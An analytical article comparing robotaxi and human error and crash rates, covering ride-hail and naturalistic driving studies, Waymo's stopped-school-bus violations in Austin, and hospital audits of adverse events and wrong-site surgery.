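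Researchers can use the near-crashes for extreme value extrapolation. But a near-crash has to be dramatic enough to set off a trigger or attract a reviewer's attention, so counting near-crashes misses errors that do neither.

### A human baseline for San Francisco's robotaxis

Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, which provides the human baseline closest to a robotaxi's work. Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) conducted the study. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, took part because it wanted a human crash rate to compare with that of its own cars. The study covered the whole city except some faster roads, such as those with speed limits above 35 miles an hour.

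The researchers used two fleets that shared some vehicles. UMTRI's fleet was large and had simpler crash detection, while VTTI's was small and had more precise instruments. After removing duplicate miles, the researchers had 5.6 million miles and estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million miles.

The combined rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles is higher than the rate in either fleet. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) lists 36.2 for UMTRI's vehicles and 50.5 for VTTI's. The combined rate can still be correct if each set of instruments missed some crashes. Vehicles that were in both fleets show how many crashes one set recorded and the other missed, much as in capture–recapture. If 64.9 is correct for both fleets, UMTRI detected about 56% of its crashes and VTTI about 78%.

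Chen and Shladover think the method may have counted some crashes twice. If both sets of instruments record the same bump but the entries don't quite match, the model treats them as two crashes. They also found it unclear how the researchers had decided which crashes happened inside the study area. The researchers had a rate they were confident about for a small part of San Francisco, but used a higher one for the whole city. Both problems would inflate the human crash rate. Another concern is that Cruise, which stood to benefit from a high human rate, developed the statistical model itself.

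The choice of human rate completely changes the verdict on Cruise. From Chen and Shladover's figures, its driverless cars had 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles, or 60.5 per million:

| Human rate | Crashes per million miles | Cruise compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate | 64.9 | 7% lower |
| VTTI fleet alone | 50.5 | 20% higher |
| UMTRI fleet alone | 36.2 | 67% higher |
| Uber's reports to the state, 2020 | 15.5 | 290% higher |

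Uber's rate comes from far more driving, 139 million miles, but its drivers may not have reported every crash to the company. Chen and Shladover also warn that the driverless cars had driven too few miles for firm conclusions. Still, the four human rates differ by a factor of four for the same kind of work in the same city, mostly because of differences in what counted as a crash and who was looking for crashes.

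The estimates for harder impacts are more trustworthy because the two fleets' instruments did not give conflicting results for them, as they did for minor crashes. Cruise counted 66 crashes with what it called a meaningful risk of injury, generally those above about 5 miles an hour or involving a pedestrian or cyclist. That is one per 85,027 miles, with moderate statistical uncertainty: the 95% range runs from about one per 67,000 miles to one per 110,000.

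Neither rate measures errors by the driver being studied, because both include crashes that driver didn't cause, such as being hit from behind while stopped at a red light. Cruise assumed that its ride-hail drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes, which gives one such crash per 30,829 miles. That assumption is reasonable for an average driver, but it doesn't identify what the driver did wrong.

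### Could these studies find an error made once in 10 million miles?

Suppose people make a certain mistake at random once in 10 million miles, and reviewers recognise it every time:

| Study | Miles | Expected errors | Chance of seeing none | Upper limit on the human rate if none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car Study | 2 million | 0.2 | 82% | 1 in 0.7 million miles |
| San Francisco ride-hail study | 5.6 million | 0.56 | 57% | 1 in 1.9 million miles |
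| SHRP 2 | 35 million | 3.5 | 3% | 1 in 11.7 million miles |

The ride-hail study would more likely than not contain no examples of the mistake, and its upper limit on the rate would then be more than five times the true rate. Researchers using SHRP 2 would probably find a few cases, but if they found three, the 95% range for the rate would run from one in 57 million miles to one in 4 million. Three cases would be enough to show that people do make the mistake, and roughly how often, but not enough to distinguish their rate from that of a robotaxi that makes it twice as often.

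A robotaxi company has more miles to examine. Suppose Waymo's cars made the error 27 times in their 271.3 million driverless miles, which is also about once in 10 million, and reviewers found no case of a person making it. If people and Waymo had the same error rate, the probability that Waymo's cars would make all 27 errors is 58% with the ride-hail study for comparison and 4% with SHRP 2. The ride-hail study would therefore provide practically no evidence that people make the error less often. SHRP 2 would provide fairly good evidence if its reviewers could be relied on to notice the error.

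The triggers probably couldn't catch all of these errors. If they caught only half, SHRP 2 would be equivalent to 17.5 million miles with perfect detection, and the probability would rise from 4% to 18%. If they caught one in 20, it would be equivalent to 1.75 million miles, less than the 100-Car Study with perfect detection. Researchers could improve detection by having software search all the video for a particular error, but they would first have to check how often the software found known examples.

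Another limit is the number of drivers. If the mistake comes from a bad habit that one driver in 5,000 has, there is an even chance that none of SHRP 2's 3,500 drivers had it.

Naturalistic studies are therefore best for errors that people make at least once in a million miles or so. SHRP 2 could supply 35 or more examples of each such error, and even the ride-hail study would probably supply a few.

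### Which robotaxi crashes would a person have reported?

Most current comparisons still use police records because they cover far more miles than any camera study. Teoh and colleagues, whose work the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supported, made the robotaxi and human crash data more comparable by removing robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported.

The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. They merged duplicates and dropped incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or happened while a person was driving the company's car. For each of the 736 remaining crashes, they set aside the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and treated all 159, or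 22%, as reportable.

Only Waymo had published its mileage, so only Waymo's crash rate could be calculated. Its driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, based on just two crashes.

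The result depends on the authors' judgement of which crashes were reportable, but small errors in that judgement would not overturn it. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes before the authors removed the minor ones. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, or 83% more than people, which shows how misleading an unfiltered comparison would be. The authors classified 17% of the crashes as reportable. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if 203 of them, or 55%, were reportable, and it is hard to believe that the authors misjudged so many.

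As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at how often the company reports mentioned police involvement. The share was 68% for crashes they had judged reportable, 42% for the "maybe" cases and 16% for the others. The rates fall in the expected order, and the researchers suggest that they may have counted too many robotaxi crashes as reportable. But the last group was so large that it contains about half of all the crashes with police involvement. This makes their suggestion less convincing, though it doesn't disprove it, since officers may have come because a robotaxi was blocking the street.

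For rarer crashes the numbers soon become very small:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the back of another vehicle (two vehicles) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.09 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

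Waymo's cars clearly run into the back of other vehicles less often than human drivers do. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are compatible with a large advantage for either Waymo or human drivers. Waymo had no single-vehicle rollovers, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.55 over the same distance, so having no rollovers was more likely than not even at the human rate.

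An error that Waymo's cars made once in 10 million miles would have happened about five times in the study. It would probably not appear among the 64 unless it usually caused a reportable crash.

### Two human crash rates for one city

Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times as many miles and focuses on crashes that people are more likely to report. By June 2026, its cars had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, the rates were 0.29 and 1.61, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower on both measures.

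The human rates that Waymo uses differ from those of Teoh and colleagues. One reason is Waymo's 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Making the same correction to the IIHS figures, by dividing them by 0.68, shows how much of the difference this explains:

| City | IIHS human rate | With the same correction | Waymo's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
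| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 |

The figures are injury crashes per million miles, including fatal ones. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains almost the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for human drivers is still 3.6 times higher. Teoh and colleagues used the entire urban area, which includes Oakland and other cities around the bay. Waymo uses local data and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The years also differ, but geography probably explains most of the gap.

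Waymo's choice seems better for deciding whether a robotaxi makes those streets safer. But it still gives human drivers two injury-crash rates for one city, and these differ by more than a factor of three after the same correction. Location also matters on freeways, where human drivers had nearly 3.5 times as many injury crashes per mile in Atlanta as in Phoenix, according to Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*. A robotaxi error rate from one city and a human error rate from another could therefore differ several-fold even if the robotaxi drove exactly like the human drivers in its own city.

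The greater mileage allows Waymo to break down its results further than IIHS could. At the human rate, its cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they had 15. They had two injury crashes involving no other vehicle or road user, against an expected 72. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, from an expected 169 to 88, and these include cases where somebody hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference that was not statistically significant.

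Of the contacts Waymo reported, 41% changed the speed of each vehicle by less than 1 mile an hour. Waymo states that it is not currently possible to estimate a comparable human rate "with high certainty". San Francisco's ride-hail study had the same difficulty, because its two sets of instruments gave different results for minor crashes. People probably brush against wing mirrors all the time, but nobody can yet say whether robotaxis do so more or less often.

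Both comparisons use an average over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo explains that it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also says there are no public data for taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crashes. A regulator who requires a robotaxi to match a careful and competent driver therefore can't get the required crash rate from these benchmarks.

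### Comparing crashes without counting miles

Most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang compares the mix of crash types instead. If 10% of human crashes involve a driver turning across oncoming traffic, but 4% of robotaxi crashes do, the robotaxi share is 0.4 times the human share. This comparison requires no mileage data and can include every company that reports its crashes.

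Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every report by hand will not be sustainable as fleets grow. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the crashes from the companies' descriptions. The data on human crashes came from a national sample of police reports. Of 2,450 robotaxi crashes since 2021, 828 happened in years with human data, and at most 576 of these involved driverless cars.

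Jang reports a difference between driverless and human-driven crashes only if it holds under several definitions of a reportable crash. Two differences met this standard. The share of driverless crashes that involved turning across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

Other differences disappeared, including one in reversing crashes. These at first seemed to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for robotaxis as for human drivers. But any tow made a crash count as serious, and companies often tow a robotaxi that can't continue by itself, even when the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

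The mix of crashes has a simple relation to crash rates:

share ratio = rate ratio for one type / rate ratio for all crashes

In the IIHS figures, Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 0.15 times the human rate, and its rate of all crashes was 0.32 times. Single-vehicle crashes therefore made up 0.47 times as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' (0.15/0.32), which is within Jang's range. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, so their share was 3.7 times as large (1.19/0.32), mainly because Waymo's other crashes are so much rarer. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that Waymo's cars were especially dangerous to cyclists, but three crashes are too few to show that they hit cyclists more often than people do.

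The method has trouble with rare types of crash because it has even fewer crashes to work with than the rate studies do. One of Jang's comparisons rests on 167 crashes of driverless vehicles. If a type makes up one in 1,000 human crashes, we would expect only 0.17 crashes of that type among the 167, so finding none would not show that driverless vehicles are less prone to it.

The model also misclassified some crashes, choosing the right type in 74% of the cases Jang could check. Nobody could check its accuracy on turns across traffic. Its classifications tended to reflect the companies' point of view. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed the robotaxi hitting the other vehicle, the model identified only seven. Jang therefore used the points of contact to decide who hit whom. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the robotaxi hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for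 every 100 times another vehicle hit the robotaxi. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal.

This comparison uses the number of times a vehicle gets hit as a stand-in for how much it drives. Jang acknowledges that if robotaxis brake abruptly, they will get hit more often, and the comparison will overstate how well they avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Jang found no sign of this, because robotaxis in rear-end crashes were standing still slightly less often than human-driven vehicles. This is weak evidence, since a car that gets hit while braking hard is still moving.

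Phantom braking could therefore be hidden in these data. If a robotaxi brakes for a stop sign on an advertisement and gets hit from behind, the crash goes into the same category as one in which a motorist is hit after braking for a child. To tell such crashes apart, researchers need video of the seconds before them, from human drivers as well as robotaxis.

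## Do robotaxis pass stopped school buses more often than people do?

Passing a stopped school bus almost never causes a crash, so crash records contain few cases. However, some American school districts film the vehicles that do it. Between mid-August 2025 and 10 February 2026, cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, recorded about 8,000 violations, 25 of them by Waymo's robotaxis. People have used nearly the same figures to argue both that robotaxis are a tiny part of the problem and that they are 65 times as bad as human drivers.

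### From Atlanta to a second federal investigation

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident that started the dispute. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a news report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, so the regulator thought earlier incidents were very likely.

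The Atlanta case led Austin's school district to search its own video. Bus drivers had not reported any Waymos, but by 20 November the district had found 19 violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

Waymo traced the problem to a software release that it deployed widely in mid-September. Its cars have a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that after the release, cars that had stopped or were about to stop for a school bus could drive on because the software wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles,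 all of which already had the correction.

Carrier Management (2025) reported that the district counted five more violations in November after Waymo announced the update, although some of those cars may not have received it yet. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

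The faulty release probably doesn't explain every case. Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that neither stopped nor slowed down. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If the first was in May, it happened months before the release.

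Two federal agencies are still investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which studies accidents but cannot enforce rules, opened an inquiry in January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knows about happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

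### How often do people do it?

Austin's school district had its current cameras installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Police check each video before fining the vehicle's owner $300. The camera company is paid from the fines, so it has a reason to report as many violations as possible, but it doesn't make the final decision. Police issued more than 7,000 violations in roughly the first half of the 2025–26 school year. Most of these would have gone unrecorded without the cameras.

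The district's transport director told School Transportation News that there used to be 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and there are now a little over 7,000. This fall may not be real, because the district had recorded about 8,000 by 10 February, a pace of around 12,000 for a full school year.

The usual figure for illegal passes of school buses nationwide is 42 million a year, or about 233,000 a day over 180 school days. It comes from the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, which asks bus drivers to count the vehicles that pass them illegally on a single day. Drivers in 36 states and Washington, D.C., took part in the latest survey, according to *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an article in School Transportation News by the business author Jim Harris. The association scaled up their count to cover the rest of the country and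 a whole year, and Harris gives the result as 43.5 million.

This method takes little work, but it multiplies any mistake in the one-day count. Bus drivers have to watch the children as well as the traffic, so they may miss some vehicles, and nobody checks the ones they report against video. Districts where more drivers pass stopped buses may also be more likely to take part. Still, the estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for the error to be rare. Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 42 million passes a year is 13 per million miles, or one every 76,000 miles.

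Harris also cites an NHTSA study of why people pass stopped school buses. More than 30% said they didn't care, 25% were in a hurry, 24% didn't know the law and 12% were distracted. Waymo's error looks the same on video as this common human one, but it has at least one cause that people presumably don't share, which is trying to get out of the bus's way.

### Sixty-five times worse, or about the same?

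Waymo's 25 violations were 0.3% of Austin's 8,000. Robotaxis also make up a tiny share of the city's traffic, and we need to know that share to tell whether they pass stopped school buses more often than people do.

Harris compares violations per vehicle. Greater Austin has 2.1 million vehicles and 8,000 violations, or one violation for every 263 vehicles. Harris assumes Waymo has just over 100 cars, which gives one violation for every four cars, a rate 65 times as high. Koopman similarly divides Waymo's 24 violations by a fleet of 200 and gets 12 per 100 cars. For human drivers, Koopman considers only the area around the school district, using figures of about 700,000 residents and two cars per household, and gets roughly 1 violation per 100 cars.

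Koopman's ratio is therefore about 12, less than a fifth of Harris's. Doubling the assumed size of Waymo's fleet halves the ratio, and counting only local cars accounts for most of the remaining difference. Neither used an official fleet size.

Comparing rates per vehicle is unfair to robotaxis because each one drives much more than a private car. Waymo had driven 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of December 2025, and an earlier Waymo total suggests that about 4.4 million of these came after September. It drove another 5.1 million between January and March. If the mileage was spread evenly within each quarter, and was a little lower in late summer, its cars covered about 8.5 million miles between mid-August and 10 February. That is 42,500 miles per car with a fleet of 200, or 85,000 with a fleet of 100. A private car that does 10,000 miles a year would have covered about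 4,900 in the same period.

Waymo's rate is 2.9 violations per million miles. The human rate is harder to calculate without a figure for the area's total traffic, but the number of cars allows a rough estimate. If each vehicle drives 10,000 miles a year, Harris's 2.1 million vehicles would have driven 10.3 billion miles in the same period, for a rate of 0.8 per million. If 7,000 violations are 1 per 100 cars, Koopman's area has roughly 700,000 cars. These would have driven 3.4 billion miles, for a rate of 2.3 per million.

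| Comparison | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 vehicles, Harris's figures | 25 | 0.38 | 65 |
| Per 100 vehicles, Koopman's figures | 12 | About 1 | 12 |
| Per million miles, with 2.1 million private vehicles | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Per million miles, with 700,000 private vehicles | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Per stopped bus met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

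The smaller number of vehicles is probably closer to the truth, since the cameras are only on the district's own buses and many of the 2.1 million vehicles rarely go near them. But the calculation leaves out commuters from elsewhere and includes miles that local people drive outside the district. With only 25 violations, chance could also have affected the ratio of 1.3. Its 95% range is about 0.8 to 1.9, so on these figures Waymo's cars may have passed buses slightly less often than people or almost twice as often.

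If we instead use the national survey's rate of 13 per million miles for human drivers, Waymo's rate is less than a quarter of the human rate. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because it compares violations that police confirmed on video in one city with violations that bus drivers counted in 36 states.

Miles are also an imperfect measure of how often a driver encounters a stopped school bus. Robotaxis are busy on Saturday nights, when school buses aren't running. Commuters drive at the same times as the buses, which gives them more chances per mile to pass one. But private cars cover much of their distance on freeways, most of which have no school bus stops, and Waymo's cars spend more of their time on city streets, where the buses do stop. These differences work in opposite directions, and nobody has published the figures needed to tell which is larger.

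### Counting the buses that drivers met

The fairest comparison would divide violations by the number of times a vehicle met a stopped bus and had to wait. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo how many times each of its vehicles has encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer isn't public. In a separate investigation of school zones, NHTSA asked how often each car had driven through one, and the public copy of Waymo's reply appears to leave the answer blank.

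Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a local television station in January 2026 that the company's cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. If the number was 5,000, Austin's share would be about 500, since the city had about a tenth of Waymo's driverless miles that winter. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the district counted 1.5 violations a week in its November letter, which would be about one for every 330 encounters. But if "encounters" includes moving buses, the rate per stopped bus could be several times higher.

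No such figure exists for human drivers, because the cameras flag only the vehicles that pass. Researchers could produce one by watching all the video from a random sample of stops and counting every vehicle that had a chance to pass. A car stuck behind another that has stopped shouldn't count, since its driver may have no choice but to wait. Researchers would also need to record the number of lanes and each vehicle's direction of travel. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, but the rules for wider roads vary, and misjudging the law on a four-lane road is a different mistake from passing a bus while looking at a phone.

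Such a study seems feasible. If Waymo's cars pass one stopped bus in 330 and people pass one in 165, researchers would need about 7,800 encounters for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 500 encounters a week, Waymo's cars would reach that number in about 16 weeks, and human drivers in Austin would probably reach it within days.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident that shows how much such data could reveal. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. A driverless Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a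 person who advises the cars from a distance. Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it.

Six vehicles passed the bus. Five had human drivers, and the sixth was a Waymo robotaxi, whose software did better than the human drivers until a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's rate for that morning looks very bad if we divide by the number of vehicles on the road, because robotaxis are rare. If we divide by the number of times a vehicle met the bus, these six show no difference between Waymo and the human drivers, since all of them passed it. We don't know how many other drivers stopped and waited, because the NTSB doesn't give that number.

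Whether that counts as an AI error depends on what we are comparing. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. For a parent, the remote assistant is part of Waymo's service, so the violation belongs in Waymo's total. An engineer who wants to know how well the software recognises school buses would record a correct stop followed by a doubtful question, and would check what the assistant could see.

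The driver who followed the Waymo may have moved off because the Waymo did, in which case the two violations were not independent. Four human drivers had also passed the bus before the Waymo moved. If drivers copy each other, one bad decision can lead to several violations at the same stop.

### Does a fleet count as one driver?

Austin's school police argue that people learn from a fine and Waymo doesn't. Koopman quotes Assistant Chief Travis Pickford as saying that about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Harris puts the reoffending rate at 1% and says Waymo repeated its mistake 24 times. Koopman concludes that human drivers are "more trainable" than a robotaxi.

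The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. About 1% of local cars got a ticket during the semester, so an average driver's chance of getting one in half a semester was about 0.5%. If tickets had no effect and ticketed drivers were like everyone else, we would expect 99.5% of those ticketed halfway through to avoid another. Instead, 2% got a second ticket, about four times as many as expected. Fines may still work, because people who live on a bus route have more chances to offend and might have done so far more often without a fine. To measure the effect, the police would need to compare fined drivers with similar drivers who weren't fined.

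If we treat Waymo's fleet as one driver and count all its violations against that driver, we must also count all 8.5 million miles. At the human rates in the table, a person who drove that far would get between 7 and 20 tickets. Most people avoid a second ticket partly because they drive only a few thousand miles in a semester.

The idea still has some merit, because a bad software release can cause violations all over a city at once, whereas one motorist's bad habit affects only that motorist's driving. A robotaxi company can also correct its whole fleet in two weeks, so it should be able to eliminate a known error much faster than police can by fining drivers one at a time. It is therefore reasonable to judge the company more harshly when the error continues after a correction.

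### Did the correction work?

It seems to have helped in Austin. The district had recorded 19 violations by 20 November and six more by 10 February, although Waymo drove about 4 million miles in each period. Recorded violations per mile therefore fell by about two thirds, but school buses were off the road during the winter holidays, which fell in the second period, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

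Most of the incidents in NHTSA's files came after the correction, but the rate could still have fallen because Waymo's mileage grew so quickly. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, as many as in its entire history up to July 2025. NHTSA also counts passing a bus that is only starting to put out its stop arm, which makes its definition wider than the one used for traffic tickets. Still, its finding shows that the correction didn't eliminate the problem.

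One of Waymo's directors told Good Morning America that people shouldn't "expect perfection", but added that operating safely wasn't enough and that the cars had to follow the rules of the road. Peña said that none of the incidents had caused a collision and that he was confident Waymo's performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". The company also cites its low rate of injuries to pedestrians, but that rate doesn't measure whether its cars stop for buses. Waymo has some figures for human drivers, because its safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but it didn't include them in the recall report. Nobody outside the company can check Peña's claim without those figures and the number of stopped buses Waymo's cars have encountered.

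Waymo's latest statement is more useful. In November 2026 the company said it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo drove 5.3 million miles in Austin between April and June. If it kept up at least that pace in the autumn, its cars drove about 8 million miles there during school terms from April to early November. With no citations in that distance, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its citation rate at about 0.4 per million miles, half the lower human rate in the table.

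On that evidence, Waymo's cars may now pass stopped school buses in Austin less often per mile than people do, after a winter in which they probably did so at least as often. But the statement is the company's own, and the number of citations can differ from the number of violations, because police have to review the video and send the ticket first. Waymo may also now be keeping its cars away from school buses, which would protect children just as well but wouldn't show how the cars behave when they meet one.

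There is much less evidence from elsewhere. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented incidents, although Waymo had driven more than three times as far there as in Austin by the end of 2025. If Los Angeles has few cameras on its buses, we would expect no documented incidents whether or not Waymo's cars were stopping. Before someone looked at the video in Austin, bus drivers there hadn't reported any Waymos either.

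## What do clinical audits show about mistakes that should never happen?

Hospitals were surprised in the same way as Austin's school district when researchers, instead of waiting for staff to report mistakes, read patients' charts, compared blood groups and searched computer logs.

### How many harmful events do hospital staff report?

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues compared three ways of finding adverse events, which are injuries that medical care causes or contributes to. They took a random sample of 795 adults admitted to three large American hospitals in October 2004. One method counted the reports staff had filed. Another, the Patient Safety Indicators, uses software to search the codes that hospitals assign to patients on discharge.

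The third method was the Global Trigger Tool. Nurses and pharmacists look through each chart for triggers, such as an abnormal test result, an order to stop a drug or a dose of an antidote. A trigger doesn't prove that anything went wrong, but when reviewers find one, they read the related parts of the chart more closely. A doctor then checks their conclusions.

| Method | Adverse events found | Share of all 393 |
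|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 90% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

The trigger tool found ten times as many events as the software and almost 90 times as many as staff had reported. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so indifference to safety doesn't explain the poor reporting. At one hospital, a separate team read all the available records on the same patients, including those from other visits. The trigger tool had identified 94.9% of the patients this team considered harmed, while the voluntary reports had identified none.

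The three counts add up to exactly 393, so no event was counted under two methods. Either the lists didn't overlap, in which case capture–recapture would give no finite estimate of the total, or the researchers credited each event to only one method. The difference matters most for deaths, the most severe category. Of the eight deaths, four were credited to the trigger tool and four to the software. The trigger tool, the best method overall, may therefore have missed half of the deaths, though eight cases are too few to say much about its usual performance.

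The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the tool and helped pay for the study, and all the researchers had ties to it. But others have also found that staff report very few adverse events. In its assessment *Measure Worksheet*, the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses health care measures, cites government inspectors who found in 2010 that staff had reported 8 of 120 adverse events. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review that puts the share reported at about 4%.

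Estimates of how often patients come to harm vary much more. Classen and colleagues found adverse events in 33.2% of admissions, whereas earlier American studies with a narrower definition had found them in 2.7% to 3.9%. Even the same tool can give very different results. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* describes 71 teams in Sicily who used an adapted version on 14,706 records and found adverse events in 6.6%. Sicilian patients may have been less ill, their charts may have contained less detail, or the reviewers may have been less likely to attribute an injury to treatment. If Sicilian reviewers audited an AI system and American reviewers audited doctors, the AI system could look five times safer even if the two were equally safe.

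None of these percentages is a human error rate. Classen and colleagues counted injuries without judging whether anyone could have prevented them, so the total could include a reaction to a correctly prescribed drug but would leave out a wrong prescription that harmed no one. To compare AI with people on a particular mistake, researchers need a count of that mistake, whether or not it did any harm.

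### How often do surgeons operate on the wrong part of the body?

Surgery on the wrong side or site is the best-known never event, and for a long time the most familiar estimate of its frequency came from an insurer. In *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery*, Kwaan, Studdert and Zinner (2006) analysed nearly 3 million operations performed between 1985 and 2004 and found one case per 112,994 operations, excluding the spine. At that rate, a surgeon who performed 10,000 operations in a career would have about a 9% chance of ever operating on the wrong side or site.

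That rate implies only about 25 cases, so the 95% range from chance alone is roughly one in 77,000 to one in 175,000 operations. The range doesn't account for cases the insurer never heard of, such as a small cut on the wrong knee that healed within a week.

Seiden and Barach's *Wrong-side/wrong-site, wrong-procedure, and wrong-patient adverse events* examined four databases, some with mandatory and some with voluntary reporting, and estimated that 1,300 to 2,700 such events happen each year. For that many to happen at the insurer's rate, there would have to be 147 million to 305 million operations a year, which is between about one for every two Americans and one for every American.

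Much of the gap comes from what the studies counted. Seiden and Barach included wrong procedures and wrong patients, and looked beyond the operating room. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient who went to have a tooth removed and received a steroid injection in the spine instead. Staff discovered the mistake in the recovery area when the patient remarked, "All this to have a tooth out." The patient then went next door for the dental treatment. A count of wrong-site operations would leave this case out because staff gave the wrong patient an injection rather than operating on the wrong side.

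The Advisory also found a higher rate of wrong-site events in Pennsylvania than the insurer's figure, but it included near misses. If a surgeon marked the wrong leg but noticed before cutting, the event would count in Pennsylvania's figure but not in the insurer's. The two estimates may be consistent, since they measure different things.

The choice affects how hard a test an AI system would face. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its surgical robot picks the wrong site less often than surgeons. If the human rate is one in 112,994, the rule of three requires about 340,000 operations without a mistake. If the true human rate is four times as high because most cases never reached the insurer, about 85,000 would be enough. An incomplete human record makes surgeons look better than they are, so the robot has to meet a stricter standard than surgeons actually meet.

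### Finding the blood samples that carry the wrong name

For one kind of mistake, the missing detection probability can be estimated from biology. Before a transfusion, a laboratory determines the patient's blood group from a sample. Sometimes a nurse or doctor takes blood from one patient and labels the tube with another's name, which transfusion specialists call "wrong blood in tube". The label looks normal, and the person who wrote it usually doesn't notice the mistake. But if the patient's blood group is already on file and the new result differs, the laboratory knows that one of the two samples came from somebody else.

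The comparison fails when both people have the same group. *ABO Blood Group* gives the shares among white people as 45% group O, 44% group A, 8% group B and 3% group AB. If the two people are a random pair, the probability that they match is

0.45² + 0.44² + 0.08² + 0.03² = 0.40

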